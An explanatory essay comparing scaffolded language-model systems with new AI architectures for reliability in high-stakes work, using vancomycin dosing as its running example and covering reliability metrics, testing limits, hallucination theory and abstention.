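# Reliable AI in High-Stakes Domains: New Foundations or Checks Around Language Models

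## The two strategies and what separates them

Language models are programs that assign probabilities to the next piece of a text, and developers usually train them further to follow instructions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. Language models write fluently about almost anything, but some of what they write is false. In medicine, law, software and machine control, a false statement can do great damage, and people who build AI systems disagree about the remedy. One strategy, called scaffolding, is to keep the language model and surround it with things that shape or check its output, such as documents to answer from, calculators, fixed rules and human reviewers. The other is to look for new foundations, meaning a core system whose training objective or structure differs from that of today's language models.

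### One request, three systems

A doctor wants to know how to dose vancomycin, an antibiotic for serious staphylococcal infections, for a 61-year-old man who weighs 150 pounds and has a serum creatinine of 2.3. The kidneys remove vancomycin from the blood, and too much of it can injure them. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys filter poorly, so this man probably needs less of the drug than a healthy one would.

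*Assessing the accuracy and quality of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot-generated responses*, from 2024, reports what ChatGPT did with this question. It took the creatinine value to be in milligrams per decilitre without asking. In one response it wrote out the Cockcroft-Gault equation, a standard estimate of how fast the kidneys clear creatinine:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × creatinine)

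ChatGPT gave a figure of 36.3 millilitres a minute and based its dosing advice on it, but its own equation and numbers work out to 32.6. The error is hard to catch because the wrong figure looks exactly like the result of a calculation.

Newer chatbots have had trouble with similar requests. In the summer of 2025, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026), in *User Beware*, asked six free chatbots for antibiotic doses in three written cases of patients with failing kidneys. On average, the doses agreed with the researchers' reading of the literature 63% of the time, ranging from 28% for Gemini to 94% for OpenEvidence, a product for clinicians. When one person entered the same prompt three times, ChatGPT's highest daily dose exceeded its lowest by 469% on average. Three cases are very few, and the researchers concede that experts could dispute their reference answers.

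A scaffolded system handles the request in stages. It first searches a drug reference and gives the model the relevant passages, a step called retrieval. For example, Rao, Cholankeril and colleagues (2026) cut 1,343 drug monographs into 8,759 searchable segments in *Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury*. For the arithmetic, the model sends a command to a calculator instead of writing the number itself. *AgentMD* gives a language model more than 2,000 clinical calculators as small programs. A language model wrote those programs from the abstracts of medical papers, and a sample of 100 passed 91.6% of their tests, so the tools introduce some errors of their own.

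Giving a language model tools and retrieval can improve its answers substantially. In *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*, GPT-4 alone supplied 30.3% of the statements that a good treatment plan should contain across 20 cancer cases, and 87.2% with tools and retrieval. GPT-4 is an old model and 20 cases are a small sample, but a gap that large is unlikely to be noise. The language model still chooses which passage to rely on, which calculator to call and which numbers to enter.

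The third system contains no language model. Hospitals can buy dosing software built on a pharmacokinetic model, a set of equations for how a drug spreads through the body and leaves it. Researchers fit them to drug concentrations measured in earlier patients. The model in *Impact of model-informed precision dosing in adults receiving vancomycin via continuous infusion* uses pooled data from 2,554 patients. The user enters a patient's weight, age and creatinine, and the software forecasts how fast the patient will clear vancomycin. It then looks for a dose that brings total exposure over 24 hours into a target range, which in that trial was 400 to 600 milligram-hours per litre. Once the drug reaches a steady level, exposure is the daily dose divided by clearance. If the forecast clearance were 2 litres an hour, 1,000 milligrams a day would give an exposure of 500, the middle of the range.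 After the first blood test, the software revises its forecast by Bayesian estimation, which weighs the patient's measured concentration against what is typical of similar patients.

This software also has faults. Hughes, Faldasz and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Evaluation of a Vancomycin Pharmacokinetic Model Selection Algorithm*, excluded one published model because small changes in the timing of a blood sample caused large changes in its estimates. The software also needs people to run it. In the workflow that Swartling, Hamberg and colleagues (2024), in *Model-informed precision dosing of vancomycin in clinical practice*, designed for a Swedish hospital, a pharmacist enters the data, a specialist runs the estimate and a physician decides. The software does only one job, so it cannot take the doctor's sentence as input or answer a question about a drug for which nobody has built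 a model.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes the probability of a whole text by multiplying the probability of each token given everything before it:

p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

In the first and longest stage of training, developers show the model enormous amounts of text and adjust its parameters to reduce the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually comes next. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. To answer a question, the program draws a token at random from the model's distribution, appends it to the text and repeats, so the same prompt can yield different doses.

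That penalty rewards plausibility, meaning how likely a text is under the patterns of the training data, and does not measure truth. Plausible text is often true, since people mostly repeat correct facts, but the exceptions matter for drugs. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) finds that general prose names a drug's benefits about twice as often as its safety limits, while the official US label does not. A model that matched general prose perfectly could therefore give a lopsided picture of the drug.

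Later stages of training change the objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which one they prefer, and developers adjust the language model towards answers that score well. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often favour a confident answer over a hedged one, so a fabrication can score higher than an admission of ignorance. Other reinforcement learning rewards results that a program can check, such as the answer to a mathematics problem or whether code passes its tests. Microsoft AI (2026) ran many thousands of steps of reinforcement learning on its model MAI-Thinking-1 and tracked its progress on competition mathematics and programming. Correctness is part of the objective where such checks exist, but a paragraph of dosing advice can't be checked as easily.

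Researchers call the resulting errors hallucinations, though they do not agree on what the word covers. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Two meanings matter most in practice. The first is a plausible, confidently stated falsehood, such as a reference to a journal article that does not exist. The second is a claim that the supplied sources do not support, such as a dose that appears nowhere in the retrieved label, even if the dose is correct.

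Some errors involve no invented fact. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) tested 28 models on cases where a detail about the patient means a familiar warning doesn't apply. The models often applied the warning anyway. In one example, the model correctly concluded that none of the listed painkillers needed a lower dose, but then went back to tramadol, reasoning that it accumulates when the kidneys are weak. That warning is true of many patients and common in medical text.

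### Architecture, objective, procedure and surroundings

Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-founder of the start-up Scaled Cognition, says in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* that language models are "plausibility engines" and not truth engines. In assessing that claim, it helps to distinguish four things that can vary more or less independently: the architecture (how the network or set of equations is built), the training objective (the measure that training improves), the procedure that produces an answer at run time, and the surrounding system. People often take Klein's phrase as a judgment on a type of machine without making these distinctions.

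| System | Architecture | Training objective | Answering procedure | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone | Transformer network | Predict text, then earn reward | One token after another | None |
| Chatbot with drug reference and calculators | Transformer network | Predict text, then earn reward | Tokens, with pauses for tools | Retrieval, calculators, checks |
| Energy-based transformer | Modified transformer | Predict text | Repeated refinement of each token | None |
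| Dosing software | Pharmacokinetic equations | Fit measured drug concentrations | Estimate clearance, solve for dose | Pharmacist and physician |

Optimising for plausibility belongs in the third column. The penalty described above depends only on the probabilities a model assigns, so any network that outputs probabilities can reduce it. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) uses the same formula for recurrent networks, convolutional networks and transformers, the design behind current chatbots. Engineers kept the same objective when they replaced the first two with transformers.

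An energy-based model can search for answers in a new way and still aim for plausibility, as a language model does. It gives every candidate answer x a score U(x), called its energy, and searches for an answer with low energy. Any energy function also defines a probability distribution, p(x) = e^(−U(x)) ÷ Z, where Z is the sum of e^(−U) over all candidates, so low energy can mean nothing more than high probability. *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models* applies this equivalence in the other direction and treats the last layer of an ordinary language model as an energy-based model. *Transformers Energized* describes a network that refines each token by gradient descent on the token's energy. Its developers trained it on 32 billion tokens of web text to score how likely a token is to come next, so its objective is still plausibility. An energy-based model departs from plausibility only if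 its training makes low energy mean something else, for example that an answer satisfies a set of constraints.

The objective can also change while the architecture stays the same. Goodfire's *Large Language Models* describes further training of Google's Gemma 3 12B with a reward computed from the model's internal signals, and claims 58% fewer hallucinations, which is the company's own figure for its method. Retrieval changes the text that the model continues, rather than the architecture or objective, so that the likely continuation is more often correct.

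Klein can fairly reply that architecture can limit what a system is able to output, whatever its objective. His company's model, APT, predicts structured objects such as programs and database queries, according to Owl Ventures' *Scaled Cognition proposes a more reliable approach to AI*. A system that can only look up bank balances cannot invent one, though it may still look up the wrong account. APT stands for Agentic Pretrained Transformer, so it breaks only partly with current models.

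### From a longer prompt to a different core

The lightest scaffolding is a rule written into the prompt. In *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, Yeh, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked four recent models to find missing drugs in 100 invented kidney patients. For two drug classes, the prompt spelled out the criteria, and the models caught 97% to 100% of the omissions. For a third class, in patients with the most advanced disease, the prompt left out the researchers' rule and medical guidelines offer none. The models varied much more here, following the researchers' rule in anywhere from 10% to 85% of cases. The researchers do not count the low figures as clinical mistakes, since no settled answer exists.

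Retrieval and calculators come next, then a verifier, which is any procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed answer before the user sees it. Hybrids go further: the language model handles language, and another component determines the answer. For the vancomycin patient, a language model could read the notes, extract age, weight and creatinine, pass them to the dosing software and put the result into a sentence. Hambrick and colleagues favour a design like this. Systems at the far end have no language model.

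Some hybrid systems could fit under either strategy, and where to draw the line is partly a matter of taste. If dosing software sets the dose and the language model copies it out, an engineer may call the software a tool, while its maker may call it the foundation. For the patient, the important questions are which component determines the dose and whether the language model can override it.

### Who argues for what

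Klein wants the model itself to be reliable. In *Why LLMs Are Plausibility Engines, Not Truth Engines*, he argued to Bronsdon (2026) that adding models to check other models produces correlated errors instead of reliability. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, goes further and regards language models as a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. He calls for world models, which predict how a situation will change in response to an action (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

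Eve Bodnia, who heads the start-up Logical Intelligence, objects to trusting critical work to a system that writes one token at a time and cannot guarantee the result. She proposes an energy-based model that enforces constraints, though Logical Intelligence's *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning* keeps language models for coordination and for translating to and from ordinary language. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field's reliance on language models, also wants to combine approaches. In *The illusion of Generative AI, the insanity of massive bets on hyperscaling*, he calls for world models, software verification and neurosymbolic systems, which join a learned network to explicit rules.

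Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) take the opposing view in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They would keep current models and fix the incentives, since the usual tests reward guessing over admitting ignorance. The builders of retrieval and verification systems mostly work without addressing the theory. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) surveys their work on drug safety, including TxAgent, a system with 211 biomedical tools. It finds that the evidence is mostly retrospective or from benchmarks, with little sign yet of safer medication in practice.

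Nearly everyone making these claims has a commercial interest in them. Scaled Cognition raised $100 million at a valuation of about $750 million, according to The Next Web's *Scaled Cognition raises $100M to build AI that won’t hallucinate*, and its lead investor promises "a model that will not give you a wrong answer". LeCun is executive chairman of AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion for world models. Three of the four researchers who wrote the incentives paper worked at OpenAI, which has good reason to prefer that errors be blamed on the tests rather than on its product. The researchers who compared vancomycin models work for InsightRX, which sells the dosing software. These interests do not make all the claims equally doubtful, because readers can check the proofs that Kalai and colleagues published, while a promise about a proprietary model cannot be verified without outside tests.

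## What reliability means when errors are costly

A claim that an AI system is reliable means little without a definition of failure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, expect that definition along with a description of the conditions of use and evidence gathered under those conditions. For the vancomycin software, a failure could be a dose that puts a patient's exposure outside the range of 400 to 600. The conditions might limit use to adults who have a recent creatinine measurement and are not on dialysis, and good results in that group would not be evidence about children. Even with failure and conditions defined, "reliable" can refer to several properties, and a system may have only some of them.

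### Six properties

Most published tests report little besides average accuracy, the share of cases a system gets right. This measure weights all errors equally, so a dose ten times too high counts the same as one slightly too low.

Worst-case behaviour is the most harmful thing the system can do under the stated conditions. Engineers often summarise risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity, but that product can be small even when a rare violation is disastrous, because many harmless ones lower the average. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports safety separately instead of including it in its overall reliability score.

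Repeatability means that the same input gives the same result each time. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and compute (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Four successes in five runs give a score of 0.36. They tested 15 models released between 2024 and mid-2026, each working as an agent that used tools over many steps to finish a task. They switched off random sampling where possible, but results still varied, partly because rounding inside the computer depends on factors such as server load. Consistency was low for every model, and small models often matched or beat large ones. Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, while accuracy rose much more. The researchers used only two sets of tasks, one with just 26 tasks, so small differences between models mean little.

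A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A system that is right 80% of the time and gives every answer 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help the user decide which answers to check. For that, the system needs discrimination, meaning higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models were better calibrated than older ones. On GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for a general assistant, discrimination had not noticeably improved, and in some of the newest models it had got worse.

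Auditability means someone else can check a particular answer against evidence. A guarantee is an argument that every output will meet a specification if certain assumptions hold. For example, a program can guarantee that no dose exceeds the maximum for a patient's weight, assuming the weight in the record is correct. If a nurse typed the wrong weight, the program can allow too high a dose without violating the guarantee.

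### Always wrong, or right for no visible reason

Suppose a programmer forgets to convert pounds to kilograms in the Cockcroft-Gault equation. The program then overestimates clearance by a factor of 2.2 for every patient. It is perfectly repeatable, but nobody would call it reliable. The formula above would still give it the highest score, because it scores constant failure as highly as constant success. The program could even do more harm than one that errs at random, because its error affects every patient. But one test case exposes the fault, one line of code fixes it, and the hospital can recalculate every past dose.

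*An AI Odyssey, Part 1* similarly contrasts language model errors with the Pentium FDIV bug, a flaw that made some Intel processors of the 1990s divide incorrectly. The bug's errors were rare and silent, but engineers could define exactly when they occurred. They have no comparable way to bound the errors of a language model.

A system might give the right vancomycin dose 99% of the time but output only a number. Pan and colleagues would want to see its reasoning, and they count a correct answer that follows from invalid reasoning as a failure. That seems too strict for vancomycin, because a laboratory can measure the drug in the patient's blood and show whether the dose worked. A long record of good measurements is evidence that the system is reliable, however it arrives at its doses. But the record describes patients in general, and a pharmacist cannot tell from it whether the dose for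 her patient is among the 1% that are wrong.

Asking the system to explain itself is a poor remedy, because the reasoning that language models write down often misrepresents how they reached the answer, as Bowers and Ludäscher point out in *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*. They propose that a system supply evidence that others can check without trusting it. In their example, a user asks Claude whether 474,397,531 is prime. Claude correctly says yes but doesn't show why. It then produces a certificate consisting of the factors of 474,397,530 (2 × 3 × 5 × 251³), which is one less than the original number, and a second number that passes certain tests only if the original is prime. Finding a certificate can take a lot of work, but checking one takes a few lines of arithmetic.

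For a vancomycin dose, the equivalent is a list of the inputs, the equation and the target, which a pharmacist can use to redo the calculation. Legal arguments can't be checked as completely. Bowers and Ludäscher also had Claude map the arguments in a US Supreme Court case, and a program confirmed that all 92 links joined arguments that were in the map. A lawyer would still have to judge whether the map had the law right.

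### Declining to answer

A system can also lower its error rate by abstaining, which means declining to answer or passing the case to a person. Two numbers describe the result:

coverage = cases answered ÷ all cases

selective error = wrong answers ÷ cases answered

A hypothetical system answers 1,000 requests for a dose. It has high confidence in 600 of its answers and gets 6 of those wrong. It has medium confidence in 300, with 24 wrong, and low confidence in 100, with 40 wrong.

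| Policy | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 1,000 | 70 | 100% | 7.0% |
| Refer low-confidence cases | 900 | 30 | 90% | 3.3% |
| Refer low- and medium-confidence cases | 600 | 6 | 60% | 1.0% |

The strictest policy cuts the system's errors from 70 to 6 but sends 400 cases to the pharmacists, and the system would have answered 336 of those correctly. If the pharmacists err in 2% of the cases they receive, they add 8 errors, for a total of 14, which is still a fifth of the original number. At night, with no pharmacist on duty, the same policy leaves 400 patients waiting for an antibiotic, and the delay can also harm them.

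Selective error means little without coverage, because a system can reach zero error by answering one easy question and refusing the rest. Abstaining lowers selective error only if the system discriminates, meaning it tends to be less confident when it is wrong. If its confidence were unrelated to whether it was right, referring 400 cases would leave the error rate among the other 600 at about 7%. When confidence does track correctness, abstention is a form of reliability. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system recognises that its reasoning lacks support and hands the case over, and Kalai and colleagues want tests to reward abstention.

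### What a clean test record can establish

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians take as the 95% upper bound the value of p that makes this chance 5%, since any higher failure rate would make a clean record less likely still. For small p, the equation (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

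p ≈ 3 ÷ n

A run of 100 trials without a failure shows only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. Testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure to claim a rate of at most one in 10,000. If they see one failure, they need about 47,000 in total.

The trials must also resemble real use, and someone must know the right answer to each. Running one patient's case 30,000 times would not show how reliable the system is for other patients. Experts could dispute the answers even to Hambrick and colleagues' three cases, so assembling 30,000 cases with agreed answers would be a very large undertaking. Test results also go out of date. Pan and colleagues call for retesting the affected parts whenever the model, the prompt or a tool changes, and companies that sell language models replace them often.

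### Where testing runs out

Some systems have to be far more reliable than one failure in 10,000. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this limit would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, on average before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

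Fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement would still take too long. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from a program that failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. On that trend, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, use probability to reach the same limit. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failing should give it even odds of running for another t hours. She would therefore have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure before giving it even odds of running for a billion more. Prior belief in the program can make up for a shorter test, but a tester who wants even odds of a million hours and has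 time for only a thousand must more or less believe at the outset that the program will run for a million.

Redundancy helps less when programs tend to fail on the same inputs. If three programs each failed independently on one input in a million, two or more would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion, so a majority vote would be extremely safe. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini give one reason, which is that inputs that are hard for one programmer to handle correctly tend to be hard for others too. These results are a precedent for Dan Klein's complaint about using language models to check one another, although several versions did do better than one in such experiments.

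Testing can still be useful in medicine. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that testers can run faster than normal. If a system receives one input a day in use, testers who give it ten a second could show in 1.3 years that it meets even their flight standard. Requests for doses and legal memos come slowly enough for this, but an expert has to grade the answers, and grading can't be sped up in the same way. The required reliability may also be lower. Littlewood and Strigini remark that surgeons fail often enough for a moderately dependable robot to reduce the risk in some operations.

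For stricter targets, most of the evidence has to come from the design. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* argues that formal verification is practical only for systems that engineers have built with it in mind. Either strategy can meet this condition. An engineer can put a small fixed program between a language model and an infusion pump to reject any dose above a limit, and the limit will hold whatever the model proposes. A new core system can justify the same confidence if it is simple enough to analyse. But a world model or energy-based model with billions of learned parameters does not become simple enough merely because its training objective is different, and its developers would face the same testing problem as the makers of chatbots.

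Such a guarantee still covers only the properties in its specification. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a proof concerns a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match reality. The program at the pump will block an overdose, but it will let through a dose too small to cure the infection.

### What regulators ask for

According to Rabanser and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration has a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours and requires flight-critical software to run deterministically. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even a system failing at that rate would have about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They also note that the requirement for civil airliners leaves out software faults. Aviation authorities instead judge software by how its developers worked.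 DO-178, the main standard, calls for tests of the most critical code showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. This testing is very expensive, and critics have questioned how much it improves safety.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an industrial standard for safety-related control systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

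Medical-device rules do not set a common failure rate. Manufacturers estimate the likelihood and severity of each possible harm and argue that the benefits justify the remaining risk. But when they decide how strictly to develop software, the standard IEC 62304, as amended in 2015, has them assume that the program will fail and consider what harm would follow. Approval does not guarantee safety. In 2001, poorly engineered software led to fatal overdoses in Panama from a radiation-therapy machine that the US Food and Drug Administration had certified.

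The EU's AI Act is the least specific of these about numbers. It requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, to keep logs automatically and to allow human oversight. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use, but the Act sets no minimum. These duties have not yet taken effect. A chatbot that gives two different doses for the same prompt would break the aviation rule on determinism, but under the EU Act its provider could still argue that the variation was small enough to be appropriate.

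### Half the time, or four times in five

The best-known measure of progress in AI agents uses a much lower standard of success. METR, a research group in Berkeley, times skilled people on software tasks and compares the results with what agents can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long people take on tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers run the agent six times on each task, fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time, and find where the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

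Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% shortened the task more than tenfold. Extending the same curve to 99% would give a task of about seven seconds, though that figure would depend more on the assumed shape of the curve than on any observation. METR publishes no 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result.

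Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph of 50% success does not address reliability at all. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends and that it expects the same at higher levels. That is a fair defence of the trend, but the horizon at a higher success level could grow at the same rate and still be only a tenth as long.

A 50% success rate can also average over tasks with very different chances of success. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who could tell these groups apart in advance could rely on the agent for the tasks it always completes, so discrimination matters here too.

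The horizons are uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR calls any value above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. Those tasks are also tidier than most work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses company data on the tasks staff actually give their agents, and estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests.

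## Whether training for plausibility prevents reliability

The case for new foundations often begins with how language models learn. Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers train language models to produce plausible text.
2. Plausible text is sometimes false.
3. Later training does not close the gap between plausibility and truth.
4. Therefore reliable AI needs a different core system.

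The first stage of training, called pretraining, rewards only plausibility, but later stages reward other things. Nobody denies that plausible text can be false, though it matters how often and on what subjects. Most of the dispute is about later training and whether the conclusion would follow even if it failed.

### A lower limit on errors

Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model will make certain errors even if its training text contains no falsehoods and includes many examples of "I don't know". Their proof compares writing statements with the seemingly easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

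In the judging task, half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can do this task, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Let |V| be the number of possible valid statements and |E| the number of possible errors. The model accepts a statement if its probability is above 1 ÷ |E| and rejects it otherwise. The theorem is

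error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V| ÷ |E| − δ

where the error rate is the share of the model's own statements that are false, and δ measures miscalibration.

The factor of 2 appears because a mistake counts for at most about half as much in the judging task as in what the model writes. A single error makes up 1 ÷ 2|E| of the task, but a model that accepts it also writes it with a probability above 1 ÷ |E|, which is at least twice as much. Rejecting truths has a similar effect. Suppose the model rejects truths that make up 10% of real text, and therefore 5% of the task. A calibrated model writes statements from below the cut-off as often as they appear in real text, which is 10% of the time. Nearly all of the statements it writes from below the cut-off are false, because truths below the cut-off can make up at most |V| ÷ |E| of what it writes.

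Birthdays show how close the theorem's lower bound can be to the actual error rate. If a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, the best a model can do is spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the model rejects them all. The right date makes up half of the classification task, so rejecting it gives an error rate of 0.5 on that task. The theorem then gives an error rate for generated answers of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. A model that guesses at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also about 99.7%.

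Calibration here concerns the probabilities of texts, not the confidence that a model states in its answers. δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the cut-off and how often those statements occur in the training distribution. Pretraining keeps δ small, because whenever the two values differ, scaling the model's probabilities for those statements up or down would reduce the training penalty. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be very large, since people write many other things.

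The theorem therefore limits pretrained models, and later training can remove that limit by breaking their calibration. Kalai and colleagues favor doing this, and expect a well-behaved finished model to be poorly calibrated in this sense.

### Facts that appear only once

The minimum error rate is low for spelling, which follows patterns a network can learn, and high for arbitrary facts. In a simplified setting where facts are random and independent, Kalai and colleagues show that the hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

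The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of past observations that had occurred exactly once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, then about a fifth of the time the next birthday will be missing from the text, and the model can only guess it.

Besides δ, the exact bound subtracts 2 ÷ 364 for birthdays and (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N for a training set of N examples. The 20% falls to about 19% with a billion examples and to about 8% with a million, so the rule of thumb is accurate only with a lot of data. In their supplementary proofs, Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated learner that memorises every fact it has seen and guesses the rest. Its error rate is close to the bound, so nobody could prove a much higher bound in this setting.

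Some hallucinations have other causes. Chatbots are notorious for inventing references to books and articles, even though most real publications appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a poor way to store titles, and that a database would do better. Older language models predicted each word from the previous two, so they could not use earlier context to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of". On a matched pair of sentences, they had to be wrong at least half the time. Transformers have the same pretraining objective but can avoid this error because they use more of the preceding text. A better architecture can therefore remove some errors, but not those caused by facts missing from the data, such as a person's birthday.

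### Tests that reward guessing

Developers try to remove errors after pretraining, but with limited success, which Kalai and colleagues blame on the tests. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers 20.6% correctly and its GPT-5-mini 16.0%, but o4-mini also answers 76.8% wrongly, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5-mini.

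An old remedy is to subtract a penalty L for each wrong answer. A guess that has probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p)L on average. Abstaining earns zero, so guessing pays only when

p > L ÷ (1 + L)

The confidence threshold for answering is 50% when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, 75% when it is 3 and 90% when it is 9. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. A model could then guess freely in a quiz and hold back when a mistake would be serious.

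In February 2026 they tested this on four models. They first gave each model the SimpleQA questions with no mention of scoring. Then they added a check in which the model answers twice and judges whether its two answers agree, and the system abstains if they don't. The table shows the share of all questions that each model got right and wrong. The wrong share is the model's accuracy minus its score with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

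| Model | Right, alone | Right, with check | Wrong, alone | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers for three models and a third for Claude. It also lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

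Even without the check, stating a penalty of 1 in the question raised Grok's score under that penalty from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. With the rubric stated, the check improved the scores of all four models at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is weaker evidence for the original check, because the researchers replaced it there with one that picks the better of two answers and never abstains.

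At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so a program that always printed "I don't know" would have beaten them. A penalty of 9 is not excessive for a drug dose. With one exception, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Doctors also don't usually attach a penalty to their questions, and Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely specify one.

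### Whether a transformer can abstain

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reply in *Incentives or Ontology* that no scoring rule can fix a fault in the transformer itself. A transformer must always produce another token, so in their view it can only guess and cannot withhold an answer. Its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in text, so a low probability might mean that a claim is false or only that people seldom write it. On this account, "I don't know" is a stock phrase that the model produces when a prompt resembles earlier prompts that drew the same reply.

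A transformer has no separate mechanism for abstaining, but it can output "I don't know", and a user who reads that has not been misled. The response needs to appear on the questions that the model would otherwise get wrong, and the figures for GPT-5-mini allow a rough test of this. Without instructions about scoring, the model answered 37% of the SimpleQA questions, and 43% of those answers were right. When the prompt told it to guess if unsure, it answered almost everything. That added answers to about 62% of the questions but raised its accuracy by only 6 percentage points, so roughly 9% of the extra answers were right. Its abstentions therefore fell mostly on questions that it could not answer correctly, which would not happen if they were unrelated to its knowledge.

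Abstaining can also require less knowledge than answering. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that has learned no Māori can decline to answer, while one that has learned a little has to estimate how reliable that knowledge is.

Still, more than half of the answers GPT-5-mini gave without instructions were wrong, so although the signal exists, it is too weak to rely on when choosing a dose.

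Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) take their evidence from their own experiment. For *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle*, they built a database of 118,047 facts about American rivers. A language model answers a question using facts retrieved from the database. A second program breaks the answer into simple claims, such as that one river is a tributary of another, and looks each one up. It also applies rules, such as that a river's source must be higher than its mouth. If a claim is missing from the database or breaks a rule, the system replaces the answer with "I don't know".

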